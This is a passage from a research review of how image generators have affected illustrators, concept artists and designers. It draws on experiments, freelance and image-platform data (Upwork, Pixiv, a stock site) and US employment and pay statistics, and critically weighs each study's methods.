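Product design, a neighbouring trade, shows a similar split. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, asked 50 designers and 50 product managers to change the screens of a social media app until they matched a reference image. Half of each group used Figma Make, which edits designs in response to written requests. Among people who finished the tasks, those with the tool were about 20% faster, and the product managers accounted for most of the gain. The designers saved time only on the hardest task,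 with no significant saving overall. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma, whose main customers are designers, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefit to designers.

### A picture book made twice as a test

The largest time saving reported here comes from a single illustrator. *Beyond Generation* (Kawa, 2026) compares two of the illustrator's own picture books, each with 15 illustrations. The one made by hand, published in 2020, took 2,162.8 hours including planning. The one made with Midjourney v6 took 320.4 hours, or 85% less. Generating the first versions of the pictures took 1.2 hours.

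Retouching took another 235 hours, nearly three quarters of the total, mostly because the pictures had to work together as a book. Kawa spent 72 hours making the style consistent from page to page, 61 fixing objects, lighting and scenes that didn't follow from one picture to the next, and 44 on faces. Removing small flaws and evening out textures took only 12.

The 85% time saving is less impressive next to ordinary commercial work. The hand-made book took 144 hours per picture and the assisted one about 21, which matches Christopher Burdett's estimates for a fantasy illustration painted entirely by hand. A faster illustrator would have had less time to save. Kawa also gave the system around 200 earlier works as examples of the style, left out the time spent building the software, and judged the results without a blind panel. A beginner would not have 200 earlier works to supply, so the case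 is evidence that the system speeds up the work, but almost no evidence that it reduces the skill needed.

### Whether the ideas become narrower

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 60 people had 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters for a chatbot as they could. Everyone first saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. Some participants could then use Midjourney V4 for inspiration, some could use Google Images, and the rest had no help. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study counted how many of the example's features appeared in each sketch.

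The Midjourney group copied more from the example than the others. They also produced fewer ideas than people with no help, and the ideas were less varied and less original. Some participants included the example's features in their prompts, so the generator reproduced them. Others moved away from the example but then got stuck on Midjourney's images. The smaller number of ideas is less worrying, since writing prompts took time away from sketching.

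A professional digital artist interviewed by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) for *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* reported the same problem: "my ideas get locked in too easily". The artist used generators only when a client had clear requests. Wang and colleagues then tested an AI system for exploring new styles, which gave 16 professionals a greater sense of control than simple style transfer did. Both versions used AI, so the test can't show whether the artists would have done better without it.

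The evidence is mixed, because the students who made posters had more novel ideas with a generator. But the poster judges rated how novel a design looked, while Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured how far a person's sketches spread out from a common starting point. A generator can make one picture more surprising while making a set of pictures less varied. A concept artist's thumbnails are meant to be varied, so the sketching result matters more for concept art.

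Chen and colleagues looked for this effect and reported that their illustrators' pictures remained as diverse as before. They had software write a one-sentence caption for each picture, then compared the captions of pictures illustrating the same passage. By this rather blunt measure, two paintings of a girl at a window would count as similar even if their styles were completely different, and a shared glossy finish would go undetected.

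### Adverts for a real client

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, came closest to testing what clients think. They asked 36 people, mostly from a university community, to make social media adverts for a research group's new website, once with AI tools and once without. The participants had some graphic design experience, but the researchers hadn't sought out professionals. Five members of the research group and 155 online volunteers rated the 105 designs without knowing which involved AI.

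Both sets of judges found the AI-assisted adverts more creative and more unconventional, but no more useful. The volunteers also found them more attractive. The clients did not, nor did they think the adverts matched their group's identity any better, and some called the designs "too busy". Five clients are too few to detect small differences, but their verdict is plausible because they, unlike the volunteers, have to use the adverts.

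Clicks are a harder test than ratings. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compares adverts made by teams of people with adverts made by people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The adverts ran on the social network X for 20 days and drew 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Overall, the two groups' adverts performed about the same. Adverts with better writing got more clicks, so the words probably mattered at least as much as the pictures. Similar performance gives an advertiser good reason to choose the cheaper team.

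### One game character, from description to model

None of these experiments tests whether anybody can build what the picture shows. Karamitalab (2026) addressed this in a master's thesis at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, *A comprehensive study of the processes involved in developing and optimizing character designs*. Karamitalab used generators to make concept art for a stylised character in a top-down game, turned it into a 3D model, simplified the model so that a game could run it, and prepared it for animation. Sixteen artists then answered a questionnaire about the result.

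Karamitalab found that generators greatly sped up the early stages but were hard to control and didn't keep the style consistent, so a person had to intervene repeatedly. The study is useful because it shows where the work stalls, which a timed drawing test can't do. It also shows that one person can turn a generated design into an animated character.

The study can't show how much time a studio would save. Measuring that would require other artists to make comparable characters with and without the tools, preferably several times. The sixteen artists' ratings show whether they liked the character, but not whether they would have preferred a hand-made one. Karamitalab deliberately kept manual corrections to a minimum, so the ratings reflect the tools more than what a professional could achieve with them. The choice of character probably also made the tools look better, since simple shapes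 seen from a distance hide small errors that would be obvious in a realistic face.

### Older tools and missing tests

Image generators are much better now than in most of these experiments. By October 2026, researchers were testing GPT Image 2, FLUX.2-flex and MAI-Image-2.5 in *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026). Results that depend on what the generator can draw are out of date, including the 0.03 gap between artists and laypeople. Jahani and colleagues' results suggest that this gap is now smaller, at least for copying. Kawa would probably need less retouching now too. If a current generator removed all 133 hours spent on style and continuity, the book would take about 187 hours instead of 320.

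Results about people's behaviour should last longer. The working designers in the poster study still finished more slowly with a newer generator. Artists are still likely to get stuck on the first attractive image, perhaps more so now that images look more finished. The paper on varied images suggests that sameness also remains a concern.

The experiments also gave people very little time compared with real commissions:

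| Study | Time for the work | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenmann and colleagues | 2 minutes per description | CLIP |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | 20 minutes for a set of sketches | Two raters counting features |
| Jahani and colleagues | Up to 25 minutes per target | CLIP |
| Fu and colleagues | 25 minutes for one or two adverts | Five clients and 155 volunteers |
| *The Double-Edged Roles* (laboratory) | 37 minutes on average | Three design professionals |
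| Chen and colleagues | Up to 150 minutes per picture | At least five experts |
| Kawa | About 21 hours per picture | No blind panel |

Artists in even the longest controlled experiment had only about an eighth of the time Burdett allows for a fantasy illustration. Generators do best in the early stages of a piece, so short experiments probably overstate the time generators save on polished work.

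No client in these experiments asked for revisions. A generator could save the most time at this stage, by producing another version in seconds, or the least, because it might change a face when the art director asked only for a different hat. An experiment could test this by having a real art director request the same three rounds of changes from every participant. An experiment could also test consistency, with a task such as illustrating twenty cards from one fictional world instead of making one picture.

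The best judge of concept art would be a 3D modeller who doesn't know who or what made the drawings, and who records how many questions each one raises and how long the model takes to build. A design that looks worse but gives the modeller the information they need could easily score better.

The most important missing experiment would have a paying client choose between an image made by an untrained person with a current generator and one made by a professional in their usual way. The poster experiment came closest, since it included design majors without a generator and other students with one. But all the participants were students, and nobody was going to pay for the posters.

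## Data from freelance and image platforms

Participants in the experiments lost nothing by choosing the wrong picture, whereas clients on freelance sites and buyers on stock sites spend their own money. The sites record the jobs clients post and the pictures buyers license, which gives a rough view of what paying customers did after image generators arrived. The records exclude pictures that never reached a site, such as a poster a shop owner generates instead of hiring someone.

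### Separating the generators from everything else

Freelance work was changing for many reasons in 2022, so a fall in illustration jobs doesn't by itself show what effect image generators had. Most researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the tool affects with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't.

Suppose a freelance site carried 1,000 illustration jobs a month before the image generators and 720 a month one year later, a fall of 28%. Over the same year, its data-entry jobs fell by 10%, from 2,000 a month to 1,800. If illustration jobs would also have fallen by 10% without the generators, the site would have carried 900 a month. It carried 720, so the generators reduced illustration jobs by an estimated 20%.

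The estimated loss of illustration jobs depends heavily on what happened to data-entry jobs. If language models had already taken over some data entry, the true loss would be closer to 28%. If data entry had instead grown by 10%, perhaps because technology companies needed people to label data, the same 720 illustration jobs would look like a 35% loss.

Demand for the jobs that studies use as a comparison also changes in practice. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted the posts on a leading freelance site into 116 kinds of skill. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, demand grew only for skills that the chatbot complemented or left alone. A study that compares illustration with one of those growing skills will report a larger loss than the actual fall in illustration work. That larger figure is misleading unless illustration would also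 have grown without generative AI.

### Freelance jobs in 2022 and 2023

The largest reported fall in image work is in job posts. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that clients on a large global freelance site posted 17% fewer image-creation jobs after image generators came out, relative to jobs that need manual skills. The study's better-known figure of 21% is for writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT. They used about 1.4 million posts, grouped by the skills that clients tended to request together.

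The study's image group combined graphic design with 3D modelling, but the generators of 2022 produced flat pictures and could have replaced few 3D modellers directly. If 3D jobs held up, graphic design jobs fell by more than the 17% measured for the whole group. The Decoder, a news site, mentions the crisis in the games industry as another possible cause of the fall. If games companies cut their 3D work for reasons unrelated to the generators, the 17% figure overstates the generators' effect. The comparison jobs would correct for this only if games companies had cut those as well.

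Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) raises a different objection, that growth in image jobs had peaked about six months before the tools arrived. An earlier slowdown doesn't by itself invalidate the estimate, because the method allows for any trend that image jobs shared with the comparison jobs, but the estimate would be wrong if image jobs were already declining relative to them. Even so, Plagiarism Today notes that the numbers fell faster after the tools came out.

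Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found much smaller falls on the freelance site Upwork. They used the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers to compare people who offered design, image editing or art with people in other occupations. After OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the image freelancers got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the others. For someone earning the sample's average of $230 a month on the site, a 5.2% fall is about $12. Their separate estimates for writers after ChatGPT are almost the same, at 2.0% and 5.2%.

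The earnings figure is shaky. When Hui and colleagues left out their adjustments for each person's past work and ratings, it shrank to 2.2% and was no longer statistically significant. When they compared the image freelancers' results with the same freelancers' results a year earlier, it grew to 17%. Only about a quarter of the freelancers got any work in a typical month, and percentage changes are hard to estimate when most monthly totals are zero. The fall in the number of jobs is more consistent, at roughly 2% to 4% in most versions of the analysis.

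The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result:

| | Demirci and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A large global site they don't name | Upwork |
| What they counted | Clients' job posts | Each freelancer's jobs and earnings |
| Image work | Graphic design and 3D modelling | Design, image editing and art |
| Comparison | Jobs needing manual skills | Other occupations, leaving out writing |
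| Period | July 2021 to July 2023 | Until six to eight months after each release |
| Result for image work | 17% fewer posts | 2.1% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower earnings |

The dates probably explain part of the gap. Hui, Reshef and Zhou say in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary of their paper, that the data cover only the first six to eight months after each release and that the losses were still growing. They also start counting in April 2022, so several of their "after" months came before most clients could use an image generator.

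The choice of what to count may matter even more. Hui and colleagues sampled profiles still active in April 2023, which leaves out anyone who had closed an account by then. If clients post 17% fewer jobs and 15% of freelancers leave, each remaining freelancer gets only about 2% fewer jobs on average. There is no evidence that 15% did leave, but the example shows that both results could be right about the same market, with the worst-affected freelancers missing from the sample.

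### Why the higher earners lost more

Hui and colleagues also checked whether successful freelancers were safer, and found the opposite. Their published estimates imply that an image freelancer who had earned $100 on the site before April 2022 saw almost no change in monthly income, while one who had earned $1,000 lost about 8% and one who had earned $10,000 lost about 15%. (The paper attaches the extra loss to each 1% rise in past earnings, but the variable is logarithmic, so the same loss goes with a near tripling.)

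The results for other signs of quality are mixed. Image freelancers with higher success rates lost more, as did those whose past clients had asked for expert help. But a high hourly rate or a "Top Rated" badge from Upwork made no significant difference. Past earnings also measure how much work a freelancer was getting on the site, and those who rarely got any couldn't lose much.

In their Brookings summary, Hui and colleagues suggest that generators let less experienced freelancers come close to the quality of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra. The minimum-quality model predicts this for ordinary professionals, and the quality gap also narrowed somewhat in the experiment with Chinese illustrators. Hui and colleagues' paper offers another explanation, that the better freelancers kept their prices up when a cheap substitute appeared. The researchers couldn't see clients' job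 posts or which freelancers used AI, so they can't tell whether clients hired someone cheaper or made the pictures themselves.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses records of every bid on a leading freelance site from September 2021 to August 2023. It groups jobs by exposure to language models, so its main results concern ChatGPT and offer little evidence about image generators. In the exposed kinds of work, clients posted fewer jobs and some freelancers stopped bidding, but the number of jobs fell more, so each remaining job drew more bids.

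Liu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT helped freelancers from other fields move into programming, and that people with better ratings and more income per bid made most of those moves. If illustration works similarly, the first newcomers on a freelance site might be layout designers who can now offer illustration too, followed later by complete beginners. Entry would be easier, but mostly for people who already knew how to deal with clients.

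Freelance sites were already close to a pure commodity market, so the fall in posts there is consistent with the most standardised work declining first. But these studies have no comparable figures for book covers or studio jobs, so they can't show that standardised work fell by more.

### Upwork in 2026

All of these data end by the summer of 2023, when a client who wanted the same character in five pictures still had good reason to hire a person. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) extends the Upwork data to June 2026. Chin, Kala and colleagues work for OpenAI, which sells image generation, and Upwork, which makes its money from freelance hiring, so both companies have an interest in the two coexisting. The report, published in November, gives each kind of work's share of job posts but not the number of posts, and they say the figures are descriptive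 and don't establish causes.

| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year, in percentage points | Change as a proportion of the 2025 share | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% | 5.91% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% | 2.30% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% | 0.15% |
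| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.34% | +0.04 | +3% | 0.14% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% | 1.02% |
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% | 14.45% |

Illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 points of share in a year. That was about a ninth of illustration's share, but only a small fraction of graphic design's, which is nearly ten times larger. Illustration was declining much more slowly than content writing.

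A change in illustration's share of Upwork posts is a rough difference-in-differences estimate, with all other work on Upwork as the comparison group. By 2026, AI had affected much of that other work too, so illustration's share could have held steady even if illustrators had lost half their jobs. The share could also fall while illustration jobs increased, if total posts grew faster. Total posts would have had to grow by 13% for the number of illustration posts to stay the same. That much growth seems unlikely, because Chin and colleagues write that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, which means the total was falling then.

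The last column of the table comes from about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI sampled from consumer accounts between January 2025 and June 2026. Art and illustration's share of those conversations was more than five times its share of Upwork's job posts. The kinds of work that people did more in ChatGPT usually lost share on Upwork, and 43 of the 63 kinds fitted this pattern. Some clients are surely making their own illustrations, but these figures are weak evidence of how many, because the sample includes personal conversations, few of which replaced a commission.

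Chin and colleagues also analysed posts involving AI separately, including requests to improve something AI had generated. These posts had fixed budgets 52% higher than other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So clients were buying bigger projects at about the same hourly rate. A typical creative project of this kind combines generated video with editing and motion graphics.

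This is some evidence that faster tools need not reduce paid hours, since clients can respond by ordering something more ambitious. It is weak evidence for illustrators, because the figures cover the whole site and the largest single task in AI-related posts was building chatbots and machine-learning models. Clients with larger projects may also be more likely to mention AI in the first place. The growth in video posts could help illustrators who can animate, but not those who only paint.

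### Newcomers and established artists on Pixiv

Freelance sites mostly show what clients wanted. The best evidence on who was making pictures comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists publish anime- and manga-style work, which has more than 100 million registered users. For *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) collected every post on the site around the launch of NovelAI's image generator on 3 October 2022. NovelAI specialised in anime pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

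Kim and colleagues used comic artists as the comparison group. A comic character needs the same face, hair and clothes in every panel, and the generators of 2022 couldn't produce that consistency, which a single illustration doesn't need. The two groups had uploaded at similar rates before the launch. Over the following six months, established illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer pictures than if they had kept pace with the comic artists.

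Illustrators who mostly linked their posts to shops or paid subscriptions cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the others. The most productive 1%, who had posted more than about twelve pictures a month, cut theirs by around 15%. The less productive half, who had posted about once a month or less, uploaded 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped these less experienced artists with sketches or details, but call this speculative. They think earlier studies, which found falls of 21% to 38%, exaggerated the effect on artists in general by sampling popular or professional creators.

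Fewer than 0.5% of the established illustrators switched to posting mostly AI pictures after the launch, although the data can't identify artists who used a generator for a rough and then painted the final version. People who joined after the launch made about 90% of the AI pictures. There were about 23,000 such newcomers among the illustrators, roughly one in six of everyone who joined. They posted an average of 15 pictures a month, about ten times as many as the established illustrators.

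The clearest evidence in the platform data for a lower bar to entry comes from Pixiv, where many new people joined as soon as a suitable tool appeared, while most existing artists ignored it. But Pixiv's records can't show whether the newcomers could draw. An illustrator who opened a second account to keep generated pictures separate from an established portfolio would also count as a newcomer.

The newcomers' pictures also found an audience. In their first three months, AI illustrations averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for other illustrations. A bookmark saves a picture to the viewer's collection. Meanwhile, bookmarks on each illustration made without AI fell by about 30% relative to comics. This is a serious loss for artists who turn followers into subscribers. The true fall may be smaller, though, because the comparison counts any viewers who moved from illustrations to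 comics as both a loss for illustrations and a gain for comics.

Kim and colleagues also compared fan art of different franchises, since AI pictures flooded some, such as the game *Genshin Impact*, much more than others. Ten additional AI pictures a month for every 100 illustrations of a franchise that artists had posted monthly before the launch were associated with a further fall of about 11% in bookmarks per illustration. The associated fall in uploads was much smaller, at around 1.5%, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Competition for attention therefore looks well established, but it is less certain that artists stopped posting because of it. Some may have stopped in protest, or because they didn't want companies to train models on their work.

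Illustrators also changed what they drew. Among the 15% whose usual subjects attracted the most AI pictures, about a fifth of the tags describing their work had been ones heavily used for AI pictures. That share fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators whose franchises were most crowded with AI pictures started drawing characters from slightly more franchises. These changes are so small that a client would hardly notice them. An artist who drops a popular subject also loses the viewers who search for it.

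In late October 2022, Pixiv began to require labels on AI pictures, let viewers filter them out and ranked them separately, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024). Bookmarks fell despite these rules. In May 2023, Pixiv banned AI pictures that imitated a particular artist's style and removed all AI work from Fanbox, its subscription service. Kim and colleagues end their analysis in March 2023, before these stricter rules, so their results describe a fairly open market.

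The art on Pixiv looks a lot like trading-card and game illustration, but its artists earn money differently. A subscriber who pays to see more from a particular artist is much less like a commodity buyer than an art director filling a slot is. Only 2.3% of the established illustrators counted as commercial, so the site mostly represents amateurs and people who earn a little from art. A professional paid by a games company might post less on Pixiv without losing any work.

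### A stock site that let AI pictures in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI pictures and began doing so about six months later. Sellers had to label these pictures and could lose their accounts if they didn't. The site kept AI pictures out of its images of real brands for copyright reasons, so Goldberg and Lam compared 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks.

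Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and every picture costs the same. Sellers therefore can't undercut one another, which makes this an unusually clean test. The seller gets 33% of the price, or about $1 for each picture the buyer uses on a $30 plan covering ten pictures.

| Change for ordinary search terms, relative to brand names | First six months after the announcement | From the seventh month |
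|---|---|---|
| New pictures, all kinds | −11% | +119% |
| New pictures made without AI | −14% | −20% |
| Active sellers, all kinds | −14% | +88% |
| Active sellers of pictures made without AI | −16% | −22% |
| Sales, all kinds | −11% | +48% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | −13% | −32% |

(The paper's introduction gives lower figures for the increases in pictures and sales, 78% and 39%, because it reports logarithms as if they were percentages.)

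Buyers chose the AI pictures in large numbers, so a lack of demand had not kept untrained people out of this market. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by about a third, and at a fixed price the sellers' royalties must have fallen with them. About a fifth of those sellers were no longer active under a given search term, so average sales per remaining seller fell by roughly 12%.

The 88% rise in active sellers probably overstates the number of new people. Goldberg and Lam count sellers separately for each search term, so a person who starts uploading generated pictures under twenty new terms counts as a new seller in each. An existing photographer who switched entirely to AI would count as one non-AI seller lost and one AI seller gained. The number of new pictures more than doubled, which shows that making pictures got much faster, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came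 from new people rather than existing sellers with a faster tool.

The timing is also odd, because most of the fall in the number of sellers of pictures made without AI came in the first six months, before AI pictures arrived on the site in large numbers. Some sellers may have left because they expected the competition or objected to the policy. Buyers also had Midjourney by then, and could make a generic tennis ball much more easily than a convincing Starbucks cup. If they made generic pictures instead of buying them, part of the loss would have happened on any stock site, whatever its rules.

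Results also varied with the subject. Pictures of people need a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. For search terms that mainly returned pictures of people, the number of new pictures rose by 145%, compared with 87% for other terms, but fewer sellers of non-AI pictures left the market. Goldberg and Lam think the releases gave photographers a way to stand out. In the smallest, most specialised categories, production moved almost completely to AI. A narrow subject did not protect specialists, because a small category has few of them and a generator can fill it quickly.

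Stock pictures were already a commodity before 2022, and the market was easy to enter. Generative tools still brought a flood of new pictures, which suggests that they made entry much easier. Sellers no longer needed a camera, a location and sometimes a model, only a subscription and some patience with labels and titles.

### Artists who took up the tools

The Pixiv and stock site data mostly show what happened to artists who avoided AI. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied artists who adopted it. Over time, the adopters became significantly more productive, and some made pictures that their peers rated more favourably. This counts as acceleration because these people were already making art. But the artists chose whether to adopt AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who eagerly takes up a new tool. Posting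 more pictures also doesn't necessarily mean working faster, because an adopter might post rough variations that a painter would have thrown away.

Zhou and Lee also found that the most novel pictures became more novel while the average picture became less so. They measured novelty in what a picture shows and how its parts relate to one another. This fits the earlier experiments, in which generators made single posters more surprising but sets of sketches more alike. A concept artist who needs one good idea out of fifty may benefit from a better best idea even if many of the others are dull, as long as somebody has time to look through them all. For an illustrator making a single picture for a magazine, the average probably matters more.

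ArtStation, where many game and film artists keep their portfolios, is closer to concept art than Pixiv or the stock site, which have little to do with it. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) tracked the uploads of 250 randomly chosen artists with more than 2,000 followers on ArtStation and DeviantArt, another art-sharing site. Senior artists seemed to be uploading less and junior artists more. The paper suggests that juniors were using generators to work faster, and that seniors worried about theft of their art and had also been through the NFT boom, when artists sold digital certificates of ownership with their pictures.

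This evidence is thin because the sample is small and the paper includes no formal test and no check on whether the juniors were using generators. Juniors may also post more because they have less paid work, or because a studio recruiter might be looking. Senior concept artists can rarely publish their current work until the game or film comes out.

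## National statistics on jobs and pay

Government surveys cover whole countries and go back decades, unlike the records of freelance and image sites, so they can show whether artists' jobs and pay were already falling before 2022. Their main weakness is that no American category contains only illustrators or only concept artists.

### Where the official figures put artists

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* groups people who draw for books, magazines and greeting cards with painters and sculptors who sell through galleries. Concept artists have no category of their own. The closest is probably the one in the bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, which includes people who specialise in characters or scenery for games and animated films. A packaging company's staff illustrator might count as a graphic designer, and a senior concept artist who runs a team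 might count as an art director.

The bureau's payroll survey collects data from employers about their staff, so it excludes the self-employed. The employee counts below and the 2024 totals come from *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of official data by Adobe, which makes Photoshop and sells image generators.

| Official category | Employees, May 2025 | All jobs, including self-employed | Employees as a share of all jobs |
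|---|---|---|---|
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | 28,900 (2025) | 39% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 19,970 | 51,900 (2025) | 38% |
| Art directors | 53,070 | 135,000 (2024) | 39% |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | 265,900 (2024) | 74% |

The shares are approximate because the two counts use different methods. The official pay figures also cover only employees, not the self-employed. The federal government is the best-paying large employer of craft and fine artists, at a median of $115,150 a year, but that salary is a poor guide to what a magazine illustrator earns per picture. The British income surveys include the self-employed, but nobody ran them between 2010 and 2023.

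The US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped producing separate accounts for arts and culture in February 2026, according to Córdova's *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (2026).

### Animators, illustrators and graphic designers since 2005

The payroll counts for animators come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* and the editions for 2011 and 2020 through 2023. The 2025 figures are from Adobe.

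| May | Special effects artists and animators on payrolls | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 31,500 | No figure |
| 2011 | 28,400 | $60,840 |
| 2020 | 26,460 | $77,700 |
| 2021 | 20,430 | $78,790 |
| 2022 | 35,990 | $98,950 |
| 2023 | 29,940 | $99,060 |
| 2025 | 19,970 | $102,030 |

The number of these jobs fell by about 45% between 2022 and 2025. But the 2025 count is only 2% below 2021's, so the size of the fall depends almost entirely on the starting year.

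The 2022 employment figure is 76% higher than the previous year's, a much larger rise than sampling error can explain. California accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase, and median pay rose by 26% that year. Some large, well-paying Californian studios may have resumed hiring after the pandemic, or the survey may have included employers it had previously missed. Either way, 2022 is a poor baseline. The longer series suggests that payroll jobs were already shrinking slowly, since there were fewer in 2020 than in 2008.

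Animators' pay grew strongly until 2022 and then stalled. Between 2022 and 2025, the median rose by only 3%, while consumer prices rose by about 10%. The 10th percentile rose by 11%, from $52,660 to $58,600, and the 90th percentile rose by just 2%. A tool that sets a minimum quality would narrow the gap between low and high pay, but so would studios laying off their worst-paid juniors.

The number of payroll jobs for illustrators has hardly changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 10,390 fine artists, against 11,220 twenty years later. Their median pay rose from $41,280 to $46,460 by 2015 and $55,490 by 2025, but after inflation it fell by about 7% in the first decade and 12% in the second. Most of the second fall came after 2021, which fits the arrival of image generators but also a period when prices rose faster than many people's wages.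 The median dropped by 8.4% in the last year, but Adobe warns against reading much into a single year for such a small occupation.

The series for graphic designers, a much larger group, is steadier. Vault's careers guide *Artists* lists 212,720 of them, alongside an animator count that matches the official one for 2023. The payroll count fell 7.7%, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 a year later. Designers' pay roughly kept up with prices that year, so employers seem to have cut jobs before wages. Graphic designers also lay out pages and build presentations, so the fall doesn't show the effect of image tools alone.

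The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3% fewer jobs for fine artists by 2035 because generated pictures may compete with illustrators. It projects almost no change for animators, partly because AI may reduce demand by speeding up some tasks. These reasons roughly match the two claims about image generators, that they replace illustrators and that they speed up animators' work. A year earlier, the bureau had projected a 1.2% fall for fine artists and a 1.6% rise for animators. All these changes are much smaller than the swings in the payroll counts.

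### Makridis's study of artists' pay and hours

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis 2025, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) is the most careful test of whether AI has hurt American artists. It is a difference-in-differences study that compares arts occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with, rather than dividing them into two groups. If AI was harming artists, pay and employment should have done worse after late 2022 in the occupations where that share was high.

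Makridis's scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* range from about 0.70 for music directors and composers to 0.04 for dancers, with special effects artists and animators at 0.54, art directors at about 0.50 and actors at 0.18. He combined 2017 to 2024 data from the payroll survey and the American Community Survey, which includes freelancers because it surveys households. He also used a panel of workers run by the polling company Gallup, where he is a researcher.

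Pay in the high-scoring occupations moved much like pay in the others. Some estimates were slightly positive, and none showed a sharp fall. The evidence on jobs was mixed, with some versions of the analysis showing weaker growth in 2023 for the more exposed occupations. The result for hours was clearer. Hours rose in the more exposed occupations from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024.

In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may have been producing more versions and doing more coordination without earning more for it. If this took more hours, their hourly pay would have fallen while their annual earnings held steady. For example, an artist who earns $50,000 for 2,000 hours makes $25 an hour, while one who needs 2,200 hours to earn the same makes about $22.70.

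AI is a doubtful cause, though, because neither ChatGPT nor the image generators had been out long enough to affect artists' hours much in 2022. Something else, perhaps the recovery from the pandemic, probably explains at least the start of the rise.

The study's measure of exposure is a bigger problem for illustration because it was designed around language models, though it does capture some visual work, as the animators' score shows. A producer can score highly because a chatbot drafts plans and emails, while the threat to an illustrator comes from image generators. If these tools cut illustrators' pay but illustrators had only a middling score, the loss would hardly affect the comparison between high- and low-scoring occupations. If illustrators scored low, their losses would make the high-scoring occupations look better.

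The category of "artists" is also very wide, including dancers, disc jockeys and film producers, whose incomes depend on concerts and film shoots. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023. The strikes stopped work for actors, who have low scores, and for art directors and producers, who have high scores, so they could have pushed the employment result either way. Because the household survey records one main job per person, an illustrator who starts working mostly in a café drops out of the figures for artists.

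In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis calls his findings "somewhat positive" because the statistical uncertainty is large, and says they cover only the early days of generative AI. His data end in 2024, just before the sharp fall in graphic designers' jobs. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in pay across the arts, but weak evidence about illustrators.

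### Two hundred thousand lost jobs

The data journalist Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years. Film, television and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. He found comparable losses only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

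Wilkins (2026) repeated the number in an article titled *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, but Politano himself thinks it is extremely difficult to establish how much of the loss is due to AI. His best evidence that AI contributed is that nearly every digital branch of the arts has lost jobs while live entertainment has grown, though streaming cuts and social media would also hurt films and magazines more than concerts.

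Politano's figure counts jobs by industry rather than by occupation, so it includes a film studio's accountants and drivers but leaves out an illustrator at a toy company. In May 2023, special effects artists and animators made up 3% of employees in film and video. If the losses in film were spread evenly across occupations, about 3,000 of the 100,000 lost jobs would have been theirs, and concept artists would account for only some of those.

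Several causes other than AI clearly matter:

- **Streaming cuts.** Studios spent heavily to win subscribers and then cut back. TheWrap's *Entertainment and Media Layoffs Up 18% With Over 17,000 Jobs Slashed* reports that the number of films and shows shot in Los Angeles County and released fell from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, or 31%. The 2022 number included a pandemic backlog. Even so, the fall is close to the loss of nearly a third of American film jobs, which suggests fewer productions more than fewer people on each one.
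- **Moving abroad and mergers.** Axios (2026) lists both alongside the end of the streaming boom, and calls the decline "more complicated" than AI.
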